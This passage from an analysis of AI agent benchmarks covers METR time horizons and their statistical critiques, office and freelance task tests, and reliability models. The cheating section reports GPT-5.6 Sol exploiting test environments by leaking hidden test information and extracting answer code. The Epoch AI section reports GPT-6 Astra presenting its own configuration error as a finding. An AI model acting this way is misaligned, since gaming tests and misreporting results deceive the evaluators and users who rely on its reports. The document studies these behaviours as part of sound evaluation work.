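The January 2026 revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It reused earlier results for the oldest models, which it hadn't retested, and the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161), and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89.

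When METR changed the tasks, its estimate of the time horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, though the models themselves hadn't changed. This made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time is inside the old confidence interval, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the interval allows for a completely new set of tasks and most of the tasks were the same. The estimated speed of progress evidently depends a good deal on which tasks METR includes.

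METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

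A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, three times the growth in the original paper. It equals about 110 days, which is between the two figures METR had already published in January for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it isn't evidence that progress sped up during 2026. The update does show that the fast trend continued on longer tasks, where it could have broken down.

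The table gives 50% time horizons for seven models. The first five estimates are from METR's January revision, the sixth is the one Cotra used, and the last is from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The right-hand column is the top of each interval divided by the estimate, which shows how far the true value might exceed the estimate.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Top of interval ÷ estimate |
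|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.5 |

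These estimates bear directly on claim 1, that agents can do a day's programming. METR's test is stricter than claim 1 because its agents get no help, while claim 1 allows one intervention. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol both have estimates above eight hours, but their intervals start at about five hours, so neither estimate establishes the claim. An estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra would establish it for tasks like METR's, unless the human times are about five times too high.

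### Too few long tasks, and guessed human times

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that it often fails. By early 2026 METR was running out of them. The tasks used to measure the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January revision raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

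When an agent passes most of the tasks, the 50% point is beyond the longest task in the data, and small changes in the results can move it a long way. Suppose an agent succeeds at 75% of eight-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at 24 hours. If there are ten 16-hour tasks and the agent passes one more of them, its success rate on those tasks rises to 70%, and the curve becomes flatter and reaches 50% at about 166 hours. METR's fit is less sensitive because it uses all the tasks, but it has a milder form of the same problem. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

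Adding more long tasks narrows the interval around the estimate. In the January revision, it lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But timing people on a week-long task means paying several experts for a week each, and some of them will fail. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates.

Suitable tasks may also be hard to find, whatever the budget. METR requires each task to be one coherent piece of work, but Cotra suspects that most very long projects break down into shorter ones. If so, those projects wouldn't qualify, and month-long tasks would have to come from unusual kinds of work, such as proving a difficult theorem.

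METR's calculation treats every human time as exact, even if it comes from only two people or is a guess. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for the uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons were much less stable. Including the uncertainty widened their confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the estimates by 28% to 47%. Ignoring failures makes a task look quicker than it is, because the people who would have needed longest tend to be left out of the average. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every time horizon by 2.3.

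The trend stays the same because an error that changes every task's time by the same factor cancels out. If every human time is twice what it should be, every time horizon is too, and the horizons still double just as often. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the trend. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR introduced one by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, but lacks the data to test this. If so, an ordinary professional would take longer on those tasks than the times METR recorded, recent models have longer time horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time is shorter.

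Whether an agent meets a threshold such as eight hours depends on the measured level, which is the less reliable part of the measurement. If the error is 2.3 times in either direction, the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6 could be as low as about 5 hours or as high as about 28, and the ordinary confidence interval adds further uncertainty.

The scaffold also affects the estimates. In January METR moved its tests to different software and reran five models on the old tasks. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, but METR found a statistically significant drop in scores for o3 and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

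### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same basic scaffold. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests that would score its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

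METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheated, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. When METR counted those runs as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding those runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

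How to count cheated runs depends on the purpose of the measurement. For someone about to hand over real work, a cheated run is a failure, and probably worse than an honest one because it looks like a success. For someone who wants to know what the model could do without cheating, it is closer to a missing answer, since the model might or might not have solved the task honestly. On that view, 11.3 hours is roughly a lower limit and 270 hours an upper one, assuming that METR caught all the cheating. Leaving the runs out is a compromise that works only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could have solved and tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, its score will be too high.

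METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but it owed little to the time horizon and relied partly on an expectation about the trend. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence that the trend was continuing would therefore be circular.

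METR adds that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a small change in the instructions might have produced a different estimate. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says they were checking for confidential information and that the review did not change the report's conclusions.

### Whether tasks that take longer are harder in proportion

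METR's formula treats every doubling of task length alike. Going from 5 minutes to 10 lowers an agent's log-odds by the same amount as going from 5 hours to 10. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

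The function $f$ can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can't decrease. Each model has its own $\alpha$, while all models share $\beta$ and $f$. Therefore, $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI.

A second version draws on item-response theory, the branch of statistics behind standardised school tests. Examiners can use it to estimate how hard each question is and how able each pupil is together, from the record of which pupils got which questions right. Nguyen and Fithian did this with tasks and AI models, and estimated in the same calculation how closely a task's difficulty follows how long it takes a human.

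Over most of the range, a task's difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it barely rises. An agent that succeeds at half of all 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to succeed at half of all 30-minute tasks. Getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much bigger improvement, although both steps are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

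To check that their curves weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their average predictions were more accurate than a straight line's on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around GPT-4's release. METR had tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model.

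This is a good criticism of the chart's early history. It matters less for current models, because the curved and straight versions nearly coincide for the strongest ones. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

Their warning about longer tasks seems more important. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours of human time. If there is another flat stretch, say between one week and two months, a slightly better model could show a large jump in time horizon. If there is a steep stretch, time horizons could stall while models continued to improve. A straight-line fit would not reveal either stretch. Evaluators should therefore look at the conversion curve for the longer tasks METR added in November before they treat any sudden jump as significant.

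### Whether ability has a unit

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published time horizons with their own estimates of $\alpha$, the abstract ability score. After rescaling, the two were almost identical, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's figures were closer to these ability scores than to the time horizons Nguyen and Fithian calculated with their curve. So METR's chart may in effect plot ability scores on an axis labeled in minutes.

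One argument is that ability has no natural unit, so questions about how fast it is growing have no definite answer. Lengths can be added by laying rods end to end, but there is no comparable way to add one agent's ability to another's. Benchmarks can show that one agent is better than another, but not how many times better. Any scale that keeps the agents in the same order fits the evidence equally well.

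Progress measured from the same runs can look steady or accelerating, depending on the scale. In the example above, the time horizon doubled each time $\alpha$ rose by 0.6. If $\alpha$ rises by that amount every four months, a chart of $\alpha$ over time is a straight line, while a chart of the time horizon is an exponential curve.

Measuring in minutes is meant to avoid arbitrary scores, and it partly succeeds, because it means something definite to say that agents used to manage one-hour tasks and now manage five-hour ones. But the minutes measure the tasks, and an agent with a two-hour time horizon is not necessarily twice as able as one with a one-hour horizon. In the flat stretch found by Nguyen and Fithian, for example, a large difference in minutes goes with a small difference in performance.

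METR defends its exponential trend on the grounds that, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fits time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also sees no sign of the slowdown that would justify an S-shaped curve. These are good reasons to use an exponential when forecasting time horizons, but they don't show that ability itself is growing exponentially, which may not even be a meaningful claim.

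A ranking is mostly enough to judge the three claims about agents, because each claim sets a threshold in hours that an agent either reaches or doesn't. The lack of a unit matters more for claims about speed, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate depends on a point on METR's index of benchmarks representing the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down.

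### Whether the tasks are too unlike real work

Critics also object that METR's tasks are too tidy. Each has clear instructions, needs no knowledge of a particular company and has an answer that a program can check. AI companies train models heavily on such problems, because a program that checks answers can also supply the training reward. An agent could therefore improve quickly on METR's tasks and much more slowly at ordinary office work.

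METR accepts most of this criticism. In its original paper, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also says its measurements of how long tasks take humans are probably too long, since the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. Both problems make time horizons overstate how well an agent would likely perform in a workplace.

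METR argues that tidy tasks make the comparison between a person and an agent fair, since neither has any background knowledge. This is reasonable for comparing models with each other or with a newcomer, but an employer would normally compare the agent with someone who already knows the job.

A short time horizon would be strong evidence against claims 2 and 3, because an agent that couldn't finish tidy eight-hour programming tasks would almost certainly fail at untidy ones. A long time horizon, like a high score on a coding benchmark, supports these claims only modestly.

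METR has also begun to change its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update included tasks that need judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The day after the update, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared projections from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found far shorter time horizons on the companies' own work.

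## Testing whether ability extends beyond coding and beyond checkable answers

An agent that does well on METR's tasks may still be unable to do work outside programming, or work that no program can score. These limits are separate, since a program can easily check some work outside programming, such as whether an agent booked a flight. Within programming, passing tests don't show whether an agent chose a good structure for a large piece of software. As the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026, most benchmarks test neither limit well because their tasks are as tidy as METR's.

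### Why agents learn checkable tasks fastest

AI companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. For example, a model might make 16 attempts to repair a bug, and a program runs the tests on each. If four pass, the training software adjusts the model to make the choices in those four more likely and the choices in the other 12 less likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a company can repeat this millions of times.

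For a business plan, someone would have to read all 16 versions and pick the best, or wait years to see which one worked. A second model can grade them, but then the first model learns to write plans that get high grades, which aren't always good plans.

Recent progress fits this account. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models tackle unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, though it had too little early data to rule one out. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their training on that setup. A program can score WeirdML too, so if this explanation is right, being able to check answers automatically isn't enough to speed up progress on a task, and companies also have to train on something like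 it.

Some coding skills surely carry over to other tasks. An agent that has learned to recover from a failed software test may also recover from a failed web search. The tests below are different ways to investigate how much carries over.

### Operating a computer through its screen

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use ordinary desktop software. The agent receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes, and a script then checks the resulting files and settings. In the original 2024 version, people completed about 72% of the 369 tasks, and the best model completed about 12%.

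In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the current version, compared with 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also estimated that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra's score isn't comparable to the human score of 72%. The tasks are different, and the model's score covers only tasks that work without an internet connection. It also includes partial credit, so an agent that met three of four requirements on every task would score 75% without completing any of them.

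Still, the result is good evidence of ability beyond coding, since an agent that could only write code would do badly at clicking through menus. It is much weaker evidence of judgment, because a script checks whether each task succeeded.

### Learning an unfamiliar environment

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent into small games without explaining the rules or the goal. The agent has to work out both by acting. Its score depends on how efficiently it does so compared with people.

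In one table, OpenAI lists scores of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Greg Kamradt of the foundation said Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels.

Part of that jump may come from the scaffold. OpenAI changed two settings when it ran GPT-6 Astra, to match real-world use more closely. According to the software company MindStudio, this setup preserves the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models ran under less favourable conditions. An agent that loses its reasoning after every move would struggle in a game about learning. So the 99.9% score may be a fair guide to what customers get, but the gap between the models exaggerates how much the underlying model improved.

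Even so, this is some of the best evidence for the part of claim 3 about work the developer didn't prepare for, because a system that could only repeat familiar routines would almost certainly fail. But the games are small, and the agent can see when it has finished a level. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

### Office work and freelance projects

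OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, uses human graders. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a sales forecast, and supplied finished versions. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's version with the human one without knowing which was which. The score is the share of tasks on which the model's version wins or ties.

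The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on just under half of the tasks. Within three months OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. These results are hard to explain by coding ability alone, but the format helps the model by providing a complete brief and the necessary files, so it doesn't have to find out what the client wants. The scoring also counts a slightly clumsy slide and an error that would ruin the client as one loss each.

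In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including law, finance and chip design. It omits fields such as government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of new models, but it is a poor way to measure generality because the omitted fields may include the ones where agents are weakest. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall despite being weak at software engineering, so coding isn't every agent's strongest field.

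The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game development. Graders compare the agent's files with those a paid freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarised the first results, from late 2025. Across 240 projects in 23 fields, the best agent produced acceptable work 2.5% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 1.7% of the time. About 46% of failures involved work below professional standard, and about 36% involved incomplete or malformed files.

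The best score on GDPval was nearly 20 times the best score on the Remote Labor Index at almost the same time. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects were longer and often required video, audio or 3D models, whereas GDPval's tasks mostly required documents, slides and spreadsheets. So a model could match professionals at producing a well-specified office document and still be almost useless for a complete project in another medium.

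The models in that round are several generations old, so 2.5% is a baseline rather than an estimate of what agents can do today. A high score on the same projects now would be strong evidence for claim 2, because an agent that was good only at tidy, checkable work would probably fail most of them.

Progress on newer office tests remains uneven. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the scores OpenAI reported rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, but only from 47.4% to 50.0% on its internal design tasks. Points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent, but someone who saw only the AutomationBench scores would expect a much larger improvement in design.

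### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI staff also gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on the organization's own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used rubrics, or lists of requirements, based on what Epoch AI expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean the task was fine to automate.

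The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

Both figures can be true because one serious fault can make work unusable. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently. It will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. If the chance rises to 95% per requirement, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how an agent can meet most requirements on average and still produce almost no usable work.

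Some of the errors were also substantive. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who trusted the write-up would have published a result caused by Epoch AI's own settings. On a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of the house style. In general, agents did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

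Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had just advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as producing "professional outputs that match industry standards". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard for an Epoch AI employee. Those two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of that standard.

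These few tasks come from one research organisation, whose standards may be higher than most. Removing tasks that agents have mastered also keeps scores down. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task and now partly automates that step, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. If evaluators drop every such task, the average can stay below 100% indefinitely while agents take over more and more of the work. Counting retired tasks as passes would make this progress visible in scores tracked over time.

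### METR's judgment tasks

METR's staff design AI evaluations, so they were well qualified to judge the AI-designed evaluations in the November update. They found none of them useful. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

Those two results are compatible, since a design can be acceptable on paper and still not be worth running. They suggest that agents are improving at this kind of work, but a change from one verbal grade to another can't show how fast. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

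In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is a purer test of judgment than designing an evaluation, since there is no code to write or run. But the result is harder to interpret, because philosophy has no answer key and the result depends on whose opinions count as correct. METR (2026) seems to have used the same kind of test in September, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 with a benchmark called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation and a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

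Agents are much better at checkable work. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said that agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. Yet agents could already complete tasks that would take a person weeks in MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI. Each task asks an agent to recreate a complex program in a different language without seeing the source code. The agent can keep comparing its version with the original, but it has no such feedback when planning against an opponent.

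Naam estimates that, at 80% reliability, time horizons projected from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the time horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than the one for Google's. These ratios are uncertain because the projections come from a general benchmark index, not from direct measurements by METR. But the ratios would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the gap to disappear.

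### Code that passed its tests but nobody could merge

Even in programming, work that passes automatic tests can be far from acceptable. In an early demonstration in August 2025, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two mature open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR then checked the agent's work with tests those developers had written, which the agent hadn't seen.

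The agent passed the developers' tests on 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's reviewers also read 15 of its submissions and found that none could be merged into the projects' main code without substantial extra work. The four that had passed the developers' tests all had too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. One of the four also had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

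METR estimated that repairing a submission would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Twenty-six minutes is about a third of the time the developers had needed to do the whole job, so the agent's work had some value, although reading unfamiliar code also takes time.

METR's finding that none of the four test-passing submissions was mergeable is limited evidence. Even if half of all test-passing submissions were mergeable, four in a row would fail one time in 16. The reviewers also weren't the projects' own maintainers, and large, mature projects have stricter standards than most software.

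Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so this result is out of date. Agents have improved a lot since then, and AI companies have started to work on the faults METR found. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a coding benchmark called FrontierCode, it told the model to follow each project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". It also told the model not to create too many test files, which is almost the opposite of the 2025 problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the main version of the benchmark.

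Agents still find private company code difficult. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes, from software that Specific Labs licensed from real businesses. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8% in September 2026. The closeness to METR's figure is a coincidence, since the tasks are different and probably much harder. Ten tasks is also a very small sample. Specific Labs scored 640 attempts, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, so they add much less information than attempts at new tasks would.

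### A study that found success across many occupations

The most encouraging evidence about the range of models' abilities comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started with O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They created two examples of each task and collected responses from several models. People with experience of the job then rated the responses from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would find the response "minimally sufficient" without edits.

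The preliminary results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings. For tasks that take people three to four hours, models' success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Average success ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair. The study covers only the parts of a job that involve text, so the 73% figure does not include physical repairs.

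The most surprising result is how little task length mattered. The fitted formula for all models together, with $t$ in minutes, is

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = 1.09 - 0.31 \log_{10} t$$

This gives a success rate of about 63% on one-hour tasks and 51% on 40-hour tasks. The drop is much steeper on METR's side of the debate. With the slope from the earlier worked example, 0.6 per doubling of task length, an agent that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length would succeed at only about 17% of tasks ten times as long, compared with about 52% on Mertens and colleagues' curve.

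Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. "Minimally sufficient" is a low standard, and success rates fall quickly under stricter ones. On the fitted curves, 56% of responses to eight-hour tasks are at least minimally sufficient, 45% are at least of average quality and 24% are of superior quality. Epoch AI, by contrast, counts work as a failure if it misses any important requirement.

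Longer tasks also differ in how many of their steps depend on earlier ones, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may reflect this. If a job has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and one mistake ruins the job, the agent finishes it only 37% of the time. If the job is a manual with 100 separate entries, an agent with the same success rate will get one entry wrong on average, which a manager may accept. METR deliberately chooses the first kind of task, while many long tasks in ordinary jobs may be closer to the second.

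The study's measures of length and quality probably flatten the curve further. Raters estimated how long each task would take, and if their estimates are noisy, the "ten-hour" group contains many tasks that really take three hours, so the groups look more alike than they are. Raters may also miss errors in long documents. It took a line-by-line audit to find the missing data in Hall's AI-written paper, and someone rating a plausible report from its text alone might easily have given it a 7.

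Finally, the study tested written responses, not agents that had to find the right files, use tools and notice their own mistakes. It is good evidence that models can produce usable text of many kinds, which makes claim 2 more likely. But it didn't test the parts of claim 2 about working without help and reaching 80% reliability in each occupation.

Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 80% to 95% on most text tasks by 2029, at the minimal standard. They call this a fast scenario because it assumes that progress continues at its 2024–25 pace. If METR is right that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025, and the speedup extends beyond checkable benchmarks, models may reach those rates sooner.

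### How to score generality

An average can hide exactly the weaknesses that matter for a claim about general-purpose agents. The following procedure makes them visible.

1. Choose the fields of work before testing any agent. Draw them from a list of occupations, not from the benchmarks that happen to exist, and include some that the developer is unlikely to have trained on. At least half should consist mainly of judgment tasks.
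2. In each field, collect real jobs that professionals have finished, with the original instructions, the files and the version they delivered.
3. Have informed graders decide whether they would accept each piece of work without edits. Mix in the professionals' versions unlabelled. If graders accept only 85% of those, then 85% is the human baseline.
4. Give the agent one attempt per job, without help, and count unfinished jobs as failures.
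5. Publish the acceptance rate in every field, the average, the lowest rate and the number of fields that reach the threshold.
6. Test the weakest field again with new jobs.

The table shows why a single number isn't enough. It gives acceptance rates for two imaginary agents.

| Field | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 98% | 74% |
| Data analysis | 92% | 72% |
| Accounting | 85% | 70% |
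| Contract review | 80% | 70% |
| Graphic design | 35% | 68% |
| Research planning | 30% | 66% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Lowest** | **30%** | **66%** |
| **Fields at 80% or above** | **4 of 6** | **0 of 6** |

Both agents fail claim 2, which requires 80% in each occupation. Agent A could take over a lot of work in four fields but would be a liability in the other two. Agent B is more general but would need supervision in all six. Ranking the agents by their lowest score would favor B, though many employers would prefer A.

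Some formulas combine average performance and unevenness into one score, but the result depends heavily on which formula is used. One cited by the reader who summarised the Remote Labor Index cuts GPT-5's score on a ten-field test from 57% to roughly 24%. Evaluators who use such a formula should choose it before seeing any results.

A second round of testing is needed because the lowest of several scores usually understates the agent's true rate in that field. Suppose an agent's true acceptance rate is exactly 80% in all six fields, and evaluators use 20 jobs in each. Its lowest score will average about 69% through chance alone. Testing new jobs in that field will show whether the weakness is real. Twenty jobs are also too few to confirm a pass, since 16 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%.

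Graders should also record which part of a job went wrong, because a single score for the whole job would average its strong and weak parts together. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick describes Claude Fable 5.2 as often expert but still well behind people in important areas. He says that these gaps occur within many tasks and are harder to describe now that they are no longer mainly simple errors. In Epoch AI's tests, for instance, agents proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

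## Testing reliability and conduct over long tasks

An agent that succeeds half the time needs a supervisor, because nobody knows in advance which half of its work will be wrong. How reliable it must be to work unsupervised depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how long the work takes to check.

Suppose a job takes a person $H$ hours, and checking the agent's version takes $c$ hours. If the agent fails, the check always reveals it, and the person then does the job from scratch. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, delegating takes $c + (1-p)H$ hours of human time on average, which is less than $H$ whenever $p$ is greater than $c/H$. For an eight-hour job that takes an hour to check, any success rate above 12.5% saves time.

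Skipping the check requires far more reliability. If an unnoticed failure wastes $L$ hours, unchecked work wastes $(1-p)L$ hours on average, and skipping the check saves time only if the failure rate is below $c/(L-H)$. For the same eight-hour job, the agent must succeed 98.9% of the time if a failure would waste 100 hours, but only 75% of the time if it would waste 12. An agent that is reliable enough to write internal notes unchecked could therefore still be far too unreliable to send out invoices.

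### A constant rate of failure

METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success, but plenty of work needs 99%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model that gives a horizon for any success rate. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. If that chance is $\lambda$ per minute, the probability of getting through $t$ minutes without failing is

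$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

This falls to 50% when $t = \ln 2/\lambda$, which is the 50% time horizon, $h$. Substituting $\lambda = \ln 2/h$ gives

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. To find the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability $p$, take logarithms:

$$t_p = h \, \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is then about $0.32h$, the 90% horizon $0.15h$ and the 99% horizon $0.014h$. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could do tasks of nearly four hours with 80% reliability, but only ten-minute tasks with 99% reliability.

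In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord calculated from the model that, at METR's original doubling time of seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it about four years after. If horizons now double every 3.6 months, those delays shrink to about six months and just under two years.

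Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. We would expect a constant failure rate if long tasks were chains of steps in which any uncorrected mistake made the whole task fail. Ord therefore took the good fit to suggest that agents were bad at recovering from their mistakes.

A more controlled test is to lengthen one kind of task and measure how the success rate falls. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with several models and task families, in 10,664 runs. Geometric decay, the step-by-step version of Ord's model, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold pattern, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some length and then dropping sharply. But the study compared geometric decay only with a threshold and a straight line, so it can't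 rule out a failure rate that gradually rises or falls.

### Why the measured gap is often wider

The table compares Ord's prediction with the 80% horizons that METR has measured on its current task set.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured 80% ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 19 min | 10 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 9 min | 32 min | 0.15 |
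| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min | 42 min | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 1 h 50 min | 54 min | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 53 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

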